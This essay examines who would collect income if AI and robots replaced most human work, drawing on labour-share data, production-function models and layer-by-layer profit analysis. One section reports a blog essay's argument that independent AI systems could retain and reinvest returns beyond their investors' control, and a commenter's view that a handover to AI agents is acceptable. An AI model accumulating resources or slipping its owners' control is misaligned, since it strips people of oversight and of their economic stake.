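# Who Owns the Machines: The Case for Human Ownership of AI Infrastructure

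## The argument for owning the machines, and its terms

Most working-age households live on wages. The case for human ownership of AI infrastructure begins with the possibility that they will no longer be able to. If AI systems and robots come to do most jobs, employers will no longer need to pay people, and the money will go to whoever owns the chips, data centres, power plants and robots. Some economists and writers on AI have concluded that ordinary people will then need to own some of that equipment themselves, partly for income and partly to keep a say in how their societies run.

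Suppose a taxi brings in £200 a day after fuel and repairs, of which £140 goes to the driver and £60 to the car's owner. The driving is labour and the car is capital. Capital covers everything productive other than human work, such as chips, data centres, power plants, robots, software and land, as well as financial claims on these things, like company shares. The driver's 70 per cent is the labour share of the taxi's income, and the owner's 30 per cent is the capital share. Economists divide a whole country's income into the same two shares.

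If a driverless car works the same streets, someone still owns the vehicle, but a trained model does the driving. The model depends on the chips that run it, the data centre where engineers trained it and the electricity that powers both. All of this is AI infrastructure, the part of capital that AI runs on and acts through. If several fleets compete, fares may fall and passengers then keep some of the saving. The rest goes to owners. The former driver earns nothing for driving and gets money from the cab only by owning part of it.

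The Harvard economist Richard Freeman made the same point with a thought experiment in IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world*. He supposes that robots become good enough to take over each person's job and earn what that person earns now. If we owned the robots that replaced us, we would keep our incomes and have our days free. If other people owned the same robots, they would collect our old wages while we looked for new work at lower pay.

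Actual labour shares are lower than the taxi driver's, and in the United States they have been falling. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series defines the labour share as the compensation paid in a sector divided by the value of its output. According to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, American workers received 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, down from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 and the lowest figure since the series began in 1947. AI does not explain most of that fall. The bureau's index, which sets 2017 at 100, stood at 94.4 in the same quarter, so most of the fall since 2000 came before 2017, when AI did very little paid work. The size of the fall also depends on how the labour share is defined, and Freeman points out that two American agencies disagree about how far it has dropped.

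### Where the argument comes from

The idea is much older than the technology. Kelso and Adler (1958), in *The Capitalist Manifesto*, held that as machines took over production, people would have to take part in it as owners, because their labour would count for less and less. (Adler's preface credits the theory entirely to Kelso.) The British economist James Meade (1964), in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, feared that automation could send nearly all output to a few property owners, with everyone else competing to be their footmen and kitchen maids. He called this the "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise" and found it hideous. IZA's *Who owns the robots rules the world* (2015) relayed a warning from Freeman's May 2015 article that workers without a stake would become serfs. In December 2024, Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L (2024), applied the argument to the extreme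 case in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do nearly all the work people now get paid for.

Kelso and Adler credited capital with about 90 per cent of American output and said that roughly 5 per cent of households owned most of it, yet by their own account people still earned more than 70 per cent of income through their labour. They explained the gap by calling wages artificially high. If wages are instead a fair measure of what labour contributes, capital's share of output in 1958 was much smaller than they claimed. Their argument depends on machines having already taken over most production, a shift that later writers place in the future.

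### What an owner owns

Ownership is a bundle of rights, and the argument uses more than one of them. In his entry on property for Econlib, an online economics library, the economist Armen Alchian separates three: the right to decide how a thing is used, the right to the income from it, and the right to sell it. The cab's owner has all three, since she picks the driver and the hours, keeps her £60, and can sell the car.

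People often hold one of these rights without the others. *Economic Property Rights* gives the example of an employee who can use an office at work but cannot transfer it to anyone. In a company, shareholders can sell their shares and have a claim on the profits, but, as Alchian notes, they delegate decisions about the company's resources to its managers. Someone whose pension fund holds shares in a driverless-taxi fleet therefore has a stake, meaning an ownership claim, and may profit from it, but has no practical influence over which neighbourhoods the cars serve. Control rights, meaning the rights to decide, stay with the managers and any shareholders large enough to influence them.

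Owners may not even receive the income their capital earns. Kelso and Adler describe a household whose capital earns $200,000 a year after tax but which receives only $50,000, with the rest going to inflated wages and to managers who hold back dividends. They call such ownership 25 per cent effective and 75 per cent nominal. The distinction can be useful even to someone who doubts their view of wages. A plan to give everyone shares in AI companies could leave everyone with little more than nominal ownership.

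### Six steps, and who disputes them

Discussions of this subject tend to run several claims together. The economist Brian Albrecht, answering one recent version in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), admitted that he "kept losing track of different parts of the argument". In order, it goes like this:

1. AI and robots can replace most human work.
2. Income then goes to capital and no longer to wages.
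3. The people and firms with legal title to the capital collect that income.
4. Ownership also brings influence.
5. Most people own little capital.
6. So societies should spread ownership before the change comes.

In *AI and the Human Condition*, a reply to the version of the argument that Albrecht was also answering, Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery objects that machines took over most agricultural labour, yet people found new things to do that others would pay for. Freeman agrees that there will be work for humans as long as machines are better at some tasks than at others, by the logic of comparative advantage (it pays to leave people the jobs where the machines' lead is smallest). But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee good wages, and Freeman thinks people could end up with the badly paid leftovers. So the argument can hold without full automation, the state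 in which AI and robots can do every kind of valuable work, though it then supports a weaker conclusion.

Economists disagree mainly about whether income would move to capital. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the essay to which both Albrecht and Thompson were replying, Trammell and Patel (2025) accept the standard view that accumulating capital has tended to raise wages, since someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, while extra hands become more valuable when hammers are plentiful. They also concede that the labour share could rise if AI leaves people indispensable for even some important goods. But they argue that sufficiently capable robots remove the need for human hands. Much of the disagreement over step 2 is therefore about step 1, specifically whether there will remain any large category of work that machines can't do.

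Suppose income does move to capital. That would not by itself make anybody poor: if everyone owned an equal slice, people would swap a wage for a dividend. The harm comes from combining the shift with concentrated ownership, and Meade wrote down how the two combine. Let *q* be the part of personal income that people earn by working, so that 1 − *q* comes from property. If a group receives a fraction *p* of all property income and a fraction *l* of all earnings, its share of total income is

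*i* = *p*(1 − *q*) + *lq*.

For Britain in 1959, Meade estimated that the top 5 per cent by income received 66 per cent of property income and 17 per cent of earnings. With *q* at 85 per cent, about where he thought it stood, they received 24 per cent of all income. If *q* fell to 75 per cent and nothing else changed, they would receive 29 per cent, because property income is more unequally distributed than earnings and would make up more of the total. Meade did not calculate what would happen if *q* fell to zero, but his figures allow a guess. With no earnings left, the richest 5 per cent would be the 5 per cent with the most property income. That group received 92 per cent of property income in 1959, so it might receive about that share of all income.

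Few people dispute that most households own little. Trammell and Patel report that 42 per cent of people in the United States owned no stocks as of 2022.

The claim that legal owners will collect the returns has sharper critics. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment (2024)*, a blog essay, argues that even with peace and working contracts, humans who began by owning everything would not keep it. New kinds of capital would appear that existing owners had not bought. Investors could not predict what each venture would earn, so they could not charge for all of it, and independent AI systems would keep and reinvest the difference. Thompson instead doubts the legal premise, and finds it contradictory to imagine that AI can do everything while property law stays the same.

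Laine argues that wealth will bring more influence once AI makes talent easy to buy. At present it is surprisingly hard to buy results, because outstanding people are rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to work for the highest bidder. The Wright brothers, with the resources of a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded operation to powered flight. But an outstanding AI researcher is a file that anyone with enough chips can copy, so wealth would turn directly into first-rate work, and people without wealth would lose their main advantage against it. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* replies that investors have little hold over the managers of the companies they own, and would have less over AI managers that think faster and know more. These positions are compatible if Laine's powerful rich run the machines and the essay's weak owners hold index funds.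 In that case step 4 is true of a founder with a controlling interest but mostly false of the ordinary shareholders whom step 6 would create.

Trammell and Patel accept that the income will go to the owners of capital and that these owners are few, but they would tax capital, globally and at steeply progressive rates, rather than distribute it. Freeman thought redistribution through taxes was unlikely, given stretched budgets and the direction of politics. He preferred employee ownership through shares, options and profit-sharing at the firm where a person works, but someone who has lost their job has no employer to provide these. Freeman (2018), in *Ownership when AI robots do more of the work*, also proposed ownership through pension funds, mutual funds and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) for citizens generally. His doubts about taxation also apply to distributing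 ownership, because a government that will not tax the owners of robots seems unlikely to give robots away.

Step 6 includes the word "before" because people who start with nothing acquire capital by saving from their wages, and after full automation there are no wages to save. Trammell and Patel expect that, without a strong tax, nearly everything will end up with those who are wealthiest at the time of the transition, or with their heirs.

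### Losing to machines, or losing to owners

Writers on this subject express two different fears, which readers often confuse. Some fear that humanity as a whole will lose property, decision-making power or both to AI systems. Others fear that humans will still own the machines, but that only a few of them will.

Human control of capital and its equal distribution among people can each exist without the other. In one world, a hundred families own every robot and AI systems own nothing. Humans are in charge, but almost all of them depend on the hundred families. In another, every person holds an equal stake, but humans together own only 1 per cent of all capital and AI systems own the rest. Redistributing shares among people would transform life in the first world but do nothing in the second, where human holdings are already equal. People in the second world would have needed rules that stopped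 AI systems from accumulating property, which is close to what *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* recommends.

The economists mostly worry about a few people owning the machines. Freeman says explicitly that the problem is who gets the benefits, not machines taking jobs. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. The blog essay allows that even if humans lost out to the machines, nearly everyone could live in great abundance while the human share of the economy shrank towards zero. A commenter replied that a peaceful and gradual handover should not trouble anyone who thinks AI agents deserve the future as much as human children do. Ownership statistics will not settle this moral disagreement.

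Laine's essay fits neither description neatly, which may be why so many people misread it. Laine later added a note at the top to correct two misreadings. Some readers took "capital" to mean only money, when it also covers factories and data centres, and others thought the main concern was inequality between people. The discussion did drift towards inequality. One of the three questions Scott Alexander raised about the essay in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* was how a smart person could get into the owning class. Laine meant that states and companies have treated people well partly because they needed people's work, and that this reason disappears once AI can do that work. The Intelligence Curse, a later essay series that includes a reworked version of the piece, takes its name from the loss of that incentive. This loss could happen even if no AI system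 owned anything, and dividends would not prevent it unless the shares also gave people some power over the institutions that no longer needed them.

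## How income could move from wages to the owners of computing power

Machines have taken over human tasks for more than two centuries, while wages in industrial countries have risen many times over. On the standard view, adding tools makes each worker more valuable but makes each extra tool a little less valuable than the one before, so its owner can earn less from it.

Trammell and Patel compare capital to water in a desert where a few people own all the oases. An owner who digs a new well earns more. But if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by more than the quantity rises, so the owners together earn less than before and everyone else gets cheap water.

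Whether capital behaves like the water depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital replaces labour. Albrecht gives an example in Economic Forces. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about 2. If firms can barely change the mix of equipment and workers, it is close to zero.

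Economists usually put the elasticity, written σ, into a formula called the constant-elasticity production function:

*Y* = [*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour, and *a* sets how much weight capital has in production. If competition pays each worker and each machine what the last one adds to output, then

capital share ÷ labour share = [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × (*K*/*L*)^ρ.

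Suppose capital starts with 35 per cent of income and labour with 65 per cent, a ratio of 0.54. Capital then grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, so the ratio falls to a tenth and capital's share drops to about 5 per cent. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is ½, so the ratio is multiplied by the square root of ten, to 1.70, and capital's share rises to about 63 per cent. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the shares do not change.

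| Elasticity | Capital share | Output | Wage per worker | Return per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 35% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.46 | 2.13 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 35% | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 63% | 3.09 | 1.76 | 0.56 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the owners are in the same position as the oasis families, with ten times the capital and about a fifth of their old income. At 2, their income grows more than fivefold. Workers gain in every row. At an elasticity of 2, their pay rises by about three quarters although the labour share falls from 65 to 37 per cent, so people who own no capital can become better off while the labour share falls.

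Most estimates of the elasticity are below 1. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) pooled 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and put the long-run elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. In the example above, that range would cut capital's share from 35 per cent to between 3 and 28 per cent. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. Their average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 once the paper allowed for publication bias and two problems of method.

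Trammell and Patel add an argument from what inventors work on. Imagine an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand robots that do the same job equally well. Making the robots 1 per cent more efficient would add ten times as much as making the workers 1 per cent more efficient, so inventors would concentrate on the robots. In reality most inventions save labour, which suggests that labour has been the scarce ingredient. (The economist Thomas Piketty, who argues that large fortunes tend to outgrow everyone else's, holds that capital has replaced labour easily for centuries, but few economists agree.)

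Trammell and Patel accept the low estimates for the past. They expect a figure above 1 once robots can build and run other robots, because adding capital would no longer require adding workers. None of the economies behind those 2,419 estimates had such robots, so the estimates can't refute the forecast. But the forecast depends on a figure that no one has observed.

### A falling labour share that accumulation does not explain

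If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1, accumulating capital should have raised labour's share of income, but official figures show that share has fallen in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* covers only nonfarm businesses. On a broader measure from the Commerce Department, pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of all domestic income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), which also reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

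Not all economists accept that labour's share of income has fallen. In an interview with Patel, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, mentioned research that found no decline when the accounting rules are held constant over time. A figure of about 60 per cent for the normal labour share also came up in the interview. That is well above either official number, another sign of how much the measured share depends on its definition.

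If the fall is real, one explanation is that technology changes what capital can do as well as how much of it there is, which would be a rise in *a* in the formula. Philip Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) draws on work by the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found two trends that should have supported American workers. Capital goods became cheaper relative to consumer goods, and richer households spent more of their budgets on things that take a lot of labour to make. The labour share fell anyway, because new technology kept creating further uses for capital.

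Even so, the economy is a long way from running without people. Trammell told Patel that capital's share of income from American computers and electronics is stable at around 50 per cent, counting the whole supply chain, including the making of the machines that make the machines. The other half goes to workers along the chain. Imas pointed out that the share of prime-age adults in work is higher than at any time except around 2000, so if the labour share has fallen, it has done so while employment has stayed high.

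### When compute can do every task

The constant-elasticity formula treats all work as one substance. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, builds a model out of separate tasks, which makes it possible to follow what happens when machines can do each of them. (Restrepo also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

A person can do one unit of a task in a given time, or a computer can do it using α operations, where α is larger for harder tasks. The amount of the task that gets done is therefore

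*X* = *L* + *Q*/α,

where *L* is the labour and *Q* the compute that people devote to it. Compute is computing capacity, the number of operations that the available chips can perform in a given time. For physical tasks Restrepo counts energy as well, and assumes that computers can control whatever machinery the work requires. The model then rests on two premises: α is finite for every task, so that enough compute could do anything a person does, and total compute grows without limit.

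Restrepo divides work into two kinds. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work unless the price of that work rises without limit. Examples might be growing food, producing energy, delivering goods and doing science. Supplementary work is valuable but can stay at a fixed amount while everything else expands. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality and judging court cases as examples, and suspects that academic economics is one too.

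In the model, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, even though comparative advantage might seem to reserve some of it for people. Suppose machines produced all the energy and only people delivered goods. Energy production would grow along with compute, while the number of drivers would limit deliveries. Extra deliveries would soon be worth far more than extra energy, so owners of compute would profit from moving some of it to deliveries. People might keep driving alongside the machines, but deliveries would no longer depend on them. Only supplementary work can remain exclusively human, because the economy can grow without more of it.

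After that, a worker's contribution changes in kind. While people are a bottleneck, extra compute makes each of them more productive, as extra tools do. Once compute can do every bottleneck task, a person who does one simply frees the compute that would otherwise have done it. Leaving aside supplementary work, output becomes a sum:

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*),

where *A* is what one unit of compute produces and *H* is the whole workforce, measured by the compute it would take to replace it. Restrepo values each person at the most compute-hungry task they can do, since that is where they save the most.

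Suppose there are 100 workers, replacing each would take 10 units of compute, and each unit of compute produces £5 a day. With 1,000 units of compute, output is £10,000 a day. Each worker earns £50 a day, and together they receive half of output. If compute grows to 100,000 units, output rises to £505,000 a day. Each worker still earns £50, but labour's share falls to about 1 per cent.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the labour share in the model:

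labour share ≤ *H*/(*Q* + *H*).

Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. At the lower figure, ten billion people would perform 10^26 operations a second. If the world's computers could perform 10^28, the limit would be 10^26 divided by the combined total of 1.01 × 10^28, or about 1 per cent. At the higher figure, the same computers would leave a limit of 50 per cent, and lowering it to about 1 per cent would take a hundred times as much compute.

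Restrepo puts present capacity at about 10^21 operations a second. At the lower estimate, that equals the brains of only 100,000 people, so the limit is now almost 100 per cent and rules out nothing. Reaching 10^28 would require a ten-million-fold increase. Capacity grew about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007 and about another thousandfold since. At the pace since 2007, the increase would take roughly four decades. The brain figures are also only a stand-in for the compute that software needs to replace a person, which could be far more or far less than a brain uses.

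### Whether wages would fall

Restrepo goes further and argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If one worker in a hundred, a cross-section of every skill, moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, their output would equal their old wages. The rest of the economy would lose what they add to output now, which equals their present wages. In a competitive economy, no such move can raise total output, so the loss must be at least as large as the gain. Total present wages must therefore be at least as high as the old total.

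The proof works only if people in the zone need nothing but each other's labour. If they also need land or energy, they have to bid against the data centres for it. Restrepo answers that AI would help expand the supply of both. A footnote adds that the total of wages and returns to land would rise in any case, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But people do not own land as evenly as they own their labour, so a tenant whose pay falls and whose rent rises is worse off even if a landlord gains.

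Many people can also lose income while the total rises. Restrepo describes two paths to the same outcome. If chips are scarce, firms automate the tasks that need the least compute first, and each skill's wage changes gradually, with temporary dips. If chips are plentiful but the software is missing, a task can be automated as soon as someone finds the method. Workers whose skill is still scarce earn a premium until software can do the last of their tasks. They then lose the premium at once, and their pay drops to the value of the compute they save.

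### A rising share and a share of 100 per cent

Restrepo assumes that compute keeps growing, but someone has to pay for that growth. In Economic Forces, Albrecht argues that Trammell and Patel jump from the plausible claim that capital's share of income will rise to the much stronger claim that it will approach 100 per cent.

People invest only if the return covers the wear and obsolescence of what they buy, plus compensation for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 per cent a year. If the return on the next machine drops below that minimum, the capital stock stops growing. Albrecht describes three scenarios. In Scenario A, the historical one, machines need workers, returns fall quickly as capital builds up, and capital's share of income settles at 30 to 40 per cent. In Scenario B, machines replace workers easily and capital's share climbs to 50 to 70 per cent, but returns eventually fall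 to the minimum and accumulation ends. In Scenario C alone, returns stay above the minimum for ever, so capital grows without limit and the labour share goes to zero.

Rapid progress in AI keeps returns up because better machines replace more labour, but it also raises the return investors need because last year's machines become obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year, investors need a return of about 33 per cent before they gain anything.

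The worked example shows how demanding Scenario C is. At an elasticity of 2, the return on each unit of capital falls to 56 per cent of its starting level during the tenfold expansion, and levels off at 35 per cent with further accumulation. If the original return was only just enough to attract investors, no one would pay for that expansion. To keep the return above the minimum investors originally required, however much capital accumulates, AI would have to make the whole economy almost three times as productive, and more than that if the minimum rose. Trammell and Patel expect enormous gains in productivity, so this doesn't rule out their scenario, but an elasticity above 1 is not enough to produce it.

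Albrecht's argument is weaker on perfect substitution, which he treats as making labour worthless. In the constant-elasticity formula, an infinite elasticity makes output a sum of capital and labour, so adding capital does not change the wage. The wage is similarly steady for Restrepo's workers once compute can do every bottleneck task. People can keep a comparative advantage and a steady wage while their share of income shrinks towards zero.

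Capital's share of income also doesn't have to reach 100 per cent to matter. Albrecht suggests that capital might end up with 70 or 80 per cent if accumulation stops at some finite point, but the reasoning doesn't rule out a higher share. If investors stopped building at 10^28 operations a second, workers would still be left with about 1 per cent under Restrepo's limit. Where accumulation stops is an empirical question about returns and depreciation, and Albrecht admits not knowing the answers to most of the predictive questions involved.

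Scenario B leaves more time and means to establish human ownership of AI infrastructure than Scenario C does. When workers still receive 30 or 40 per cent of income, households can buy capital out of their wages and governments can tax those wages.

### Work that people want from people

Ben Thompson's objection in Stratechery is about what people will want to buy rather than what machines can produce. He notes that the share of Americans working in farming fell from 81 per cent in 1810 to 1 per cent two centuries later, and that new kinds of work followed, including his own podcasting. He expects this to happen again because "humans want humans", and believes people will pay for art, company and conversation precisely because a person provides them. He adds that if Trammell and Patel assume people will still envy each other amid plenty, they should also assume people will still want each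 other's work.

Farm workers moved to jobs that machines couldn't yet do, so the precedent is a poor guide to a time when machines can do those jobs too. The claim about preferences is more interesting, and Alex Imas turns it into an economic argument in *What will be scarce?*. As automation makes ordinary goods cheap, people become richer in real terms and spend differently. Imas cites an estimate that this income effect accounts for over 75 per cent of the historical shift in spending between sectors such as farming, manufacturing and services. In 2022, American households in the top fifth by income spent 4.3 times as much as those in the bottom fifth, and the gap was much wider for things like eating out, entertainment and education. Imas expects spending to move into a "relational sector", where part of what people pay for is the person providing it.

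An experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel gives some support. Participants bid for art prints, and the researchers varied how the prints were made and whether there was one copy or many. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print but only 21 per cent to that of an AI-generated one. Imas infers that people see anything involving AI as reproducible, however few copies exist. Bids for art prints are weak evidence about a national labour share, though, and in the interview with Patel, Imas complained that economists lack the data they need, such as how much extra patients would pay for a human doctor to deliver a diagnosis after machines had done everything else.

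A small taste for human work could in principle have a very large effect. In Forethought, Trammell, who doubts that it will, shows how with a formula for a person's satisfaction:

*u* = 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)).

*K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of human services. The buyer in this example mostly likes machine-made goods, which can supply up to ten units of satisfaction, while human services can supply only one. *L* stays at 1 because the number of people doesn't grow, and prices match what the last unit of each is worth to the buyer. Human services take about 12 per cent of spending when *K* is 2, 52 per cent when it is 5, and about 99 per cent when it is 10. By then, another machine-made good adds so little satisfaction that its price has collapsed.

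Restrepo has two answers to the idea that human work will be safe. The first is that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. Few people would refuse on principle an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, never tires and knows its patient completely, or a medical system that diagnoses sick children better than any doctor. In the model, the human touch means a higher α, so machines need more compute to compete. The second answer is that where people keep a job to themselves, it is because their wages are low enough that automating it isn't worth the compute. Firms would automate if wages rose above that level, so human work can survive in the model without its pay keeping up with the economy.

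This is convincing for therapy and medicine, where people mainly want to get better. It is less convincing for work that people value because a person does it. People pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch programs play, although the programs are stronger, and no amount of compute can turn a program into Magnus Carlsen. For work like that, α would be infinite, so Restrepo's first premise would fail and the ceiling on wages would no longer apply.

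Trammell has a better reply to the examples of chess and concerts, which is that machines can take a singer's share of spending without imitating the singer, by giving people other things to spend money and time on. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their income on songs. The share spent on songs is still close to zero today, because people elsewhere invented cars, telephones and many other goods that no number of horses could replace. In the United States, wages in all of arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6 per cent of GDP. Trammell expects AI to invent new goods even faster. Human services are also at a disadvantage because they take time, and people who go to a concert can't spend that evening on whatever machines offer by then.

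Imas replies that machine-made goods displaced craftsmen when most households could afford only the cheapest version, and that this may reverse once the cheap version costs almost nothing. The relational sector also extends well beyond the arts to teaching, care and hospitality, which Imas estimates employ nearly 50 million people in the US. But many of those jobs exist because machines can't yet do them, and nobody knows how many would survive only because customers prefer a human. In a comment on the essay, Trammell objected that the rich have outspent the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, yet centuries of growth have not raised the overall share of spending that goes to them. What billionaires buy today is therefore a poor guide to what everyone will buy later, when there will be new things for sale.

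Imas and Trammell disagree less than this exchange suggests. Imas accepts that labour's share of income may well shrink and claims only that it won't fall to zero. Trammell thinks it probably will, but regards the question as open. Even if Imas is right, most workers might not benefit. Trammell points out in Forethought that a few star entertainers could keep labour's share up by themselves while everyone else's share of income fell towards zero.

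## Which assets earn the return, and who holds them now

Even if most income went to capital, many owners of AI infrastructure could still lose money. AI infrastructure consists of several layers of businesses. Data centres need chips, power and land, models run in the data centres, and other companies build applications on the models. A customer's payment for an AI service has to cover every layer, and the companies in each layer keep as much of it as they can.

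Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026 and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Nvidia therefore kept 56 cents of each dollar of sales, while OpenAI spent about $2.09 for each dollar it took in. (The two profit measures leave out different costs, but that can't explain so large a gap.)

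The model matters to a ChatGPT user at least as much as the chips behind it. But Nvidia's customers struggle to find a substitute for its chips, while OpenAI's customers can choose from several other good models.

### What lets a layer keep its profit

Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and brings in $40,000 for a data centre over its life. A rival's slower chip brings in $20,000 and sells at its production cost, also $10,000. The data centre would make a $10,000 profit on the slower chip, so it will pay up to $30,000 for the faster one, and the maker can earn up to $20,000 on each. If the rival catches up, competition pushes both prices towards $10,000 and the maker's profit disappears, although its chip does as much work as before. The data centre's profit then rises to $30,000 per chip. If other data centres cut their prices to win its customers, most of that gain passes to the people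 who buy computing.

A layer keeps its profit only while it is hard to replace, however useful it is. Trammell and Patel add that developers of new technologies have usually received less of the profit than owners of the things used alongside those technologies, and that railways did more for people who traded goods than for railway owners.

Controlling a scarce product doesn't much affect a country's income distribution if people spend little on it. Two firms produce between 60 and 80 per cent of American carrots, as Trammell and Patel point out, and this adds almost nothing to inequality. Ownership of AI chips would matter far more if a large share of all spending eventually went to them.

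### Chips and data centres

Data centres supplied about 93 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter, so its profit is a fair indication of what AI chips earn. Such large profits also give customers a reason to look for alternatives. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and AMD sells a competing range. If these catch up with Nvidia's, the shortage could shift from Nvidia's chips to memory or to the factories that make chips for all these companies, such as TSMC's in Taiwan. An investor could therefore be right about chips in general but own the wrong part of the supply chain.

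The owner of a data centre has a different problem, because the chips inside it lose value quickly. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, lose 30 per cent of their value each year. The old rule of thumb for capital in general was 5 to 10 per cent. At 30 per cent, $1,000 of chips is worth $343 after three years and $168 after five. The same amount of ordinary equipment would be worth between $590 and $774 after five years.

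Users benefit when chips become obsolete quickly. Once faster chips lower the cost of computing, the owner of a data centre full of old ones has to match the new price or leave it idle, even while still paying off the loans. A stake in today's data centres would also soon be worth little unless someone reinvested part of the income in new chips. If the people who received such a stake spent everything it paid out, after a few years they would own buildings, a grid connection and obsolete electronics.

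The large cloud companies are better placed than companies that only rent out chips, because they also control access to customers. About 44 per cent of the revenue of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, came through cloud companies' marketplaces in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The figure was 11 per cent in 2023. These marketplaces bill the customers, deduct fees and pass on the rest. Amazon and Google also own large stakes in Anthropic while developing models that compete with it. Because they have positions in several layers, they have less need to guess which one will be scarce.

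### Power, land and natural resources

Payments for the use of natural resources make up only about 5 per cent of the world's income, according to research cited by Trammell and Patel. That share is much lower than in the distant past and shows few signs of recovering. Natural resources may therefore not be the safest assets to own, even though people can't make more land or gas the way they can build more power stations and data centres.

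Land in most places is still plentiful relative to demand. Pasture in Montana costs around $920 an acre, so the price of the median American house, $411,000, would buy nearly 450 acres. City land is far more expensive, and counting it would raise the 5 per cent considerably. But city land is valuable mainly because it is close to other people, which is less useful for a robot factory than for a restaurant.

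Natural resources' share of income would rise if they began to limit growth. If robots could cheaply build chips, solar panels and more robots, these would become abundant, while the sites, minerals and sunlight they require would be scarce. Trammell and Patel presume that natural resources would eventually earn nearly all income if solar panels and robot factories filled the world, though their share may stay low for a long time before that. Local shortages could come much earlier. A field with planning permission and a high-voltage connection might sell for many times the price of the field next door, but the premium would last only until someone connected another field.

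For now, even equal ownership of the world's natural resources would not replace a wage. World output is roughly $14,000 a person, so an equal share of the 5 per cent that natural resources earn would pay each person about $700 a year.

It also matters who owns the resources. American firms are building data centres in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states because of the oil there. Gulf governments own most of that oil, so they can collect the income if AI makes energy more valuable. In South Africa, foreigners own about half of the natural resources, according to figures from Piketty that Trammell and Patel cite, so much of the gain from the same rise in prices would go abroad. A poor country with valuable minerals therefore can't count on them to replace the wages its people would lose.

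### Models and applications

Training a model is expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing, so its owner can charge much more than it costs to run only while nobody else offers anything as good. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone with suitable chips can then run these models, so hosting companies compete to offer them and the price falls towards the cost of the computing.

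Imagine a bank that pays $100 a day for a leading model to sort its customers' letters. A year later, another developer publishes a model that sorts them equally well, and hosting companies offer it for $10 a day. The original developer can match that price and give up $90 a day in revenue, or it can persuade the bank to pay for help with harder work. Either way, the bank saves money on its letters. To keep charging high prices, the developer has to keep training better models, because each one gives it only a temporary lead.

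OpenAI's losses fit this account but don't prove it. A young company may lose money because it is spending heavily on growth, and an AI company that stopped training new models might be very profitable until its rivals caught up. Revenue can grow fast. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as a year earlier and more than in the whole first half. It also lost $104 billion in the first nine months of the year (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), but much of that was a one-off charge, so the total is weak evidence about whether selling access to models is profitable.

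Applications are usually the easiest layer to enter. A small company can rent a model and start selling a product within weeks, and so can its competitors. AI also makes the software cheaper to write. Lasting profit has to come from something harder to copy, such as a hospital's patient records, a licence to give medical advice or a large group of customers who would find it inconvenient to switch.

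When competition destroys a company's profit, the money usually goes to customers as lower prices. People can therefore gain from AI without owning any of it, which is a serious objection to the claim that they must have a stake. But cheap services are of limited use to someone with no wage or dividends, because food and housing will still cost money.

Customers also gain less when companies can keep prices up. *Unequal Ownership* (Eldar and Van Loo, 2025) cites a finding that American companies' markups over the cost of producing one more unit had risen from 21 per cent to 61 per cent by 2016. The size of that increase depends on how one measures costs. But if markups rise, most households pay more as customers and get the money back only to the extent that they own the companies.

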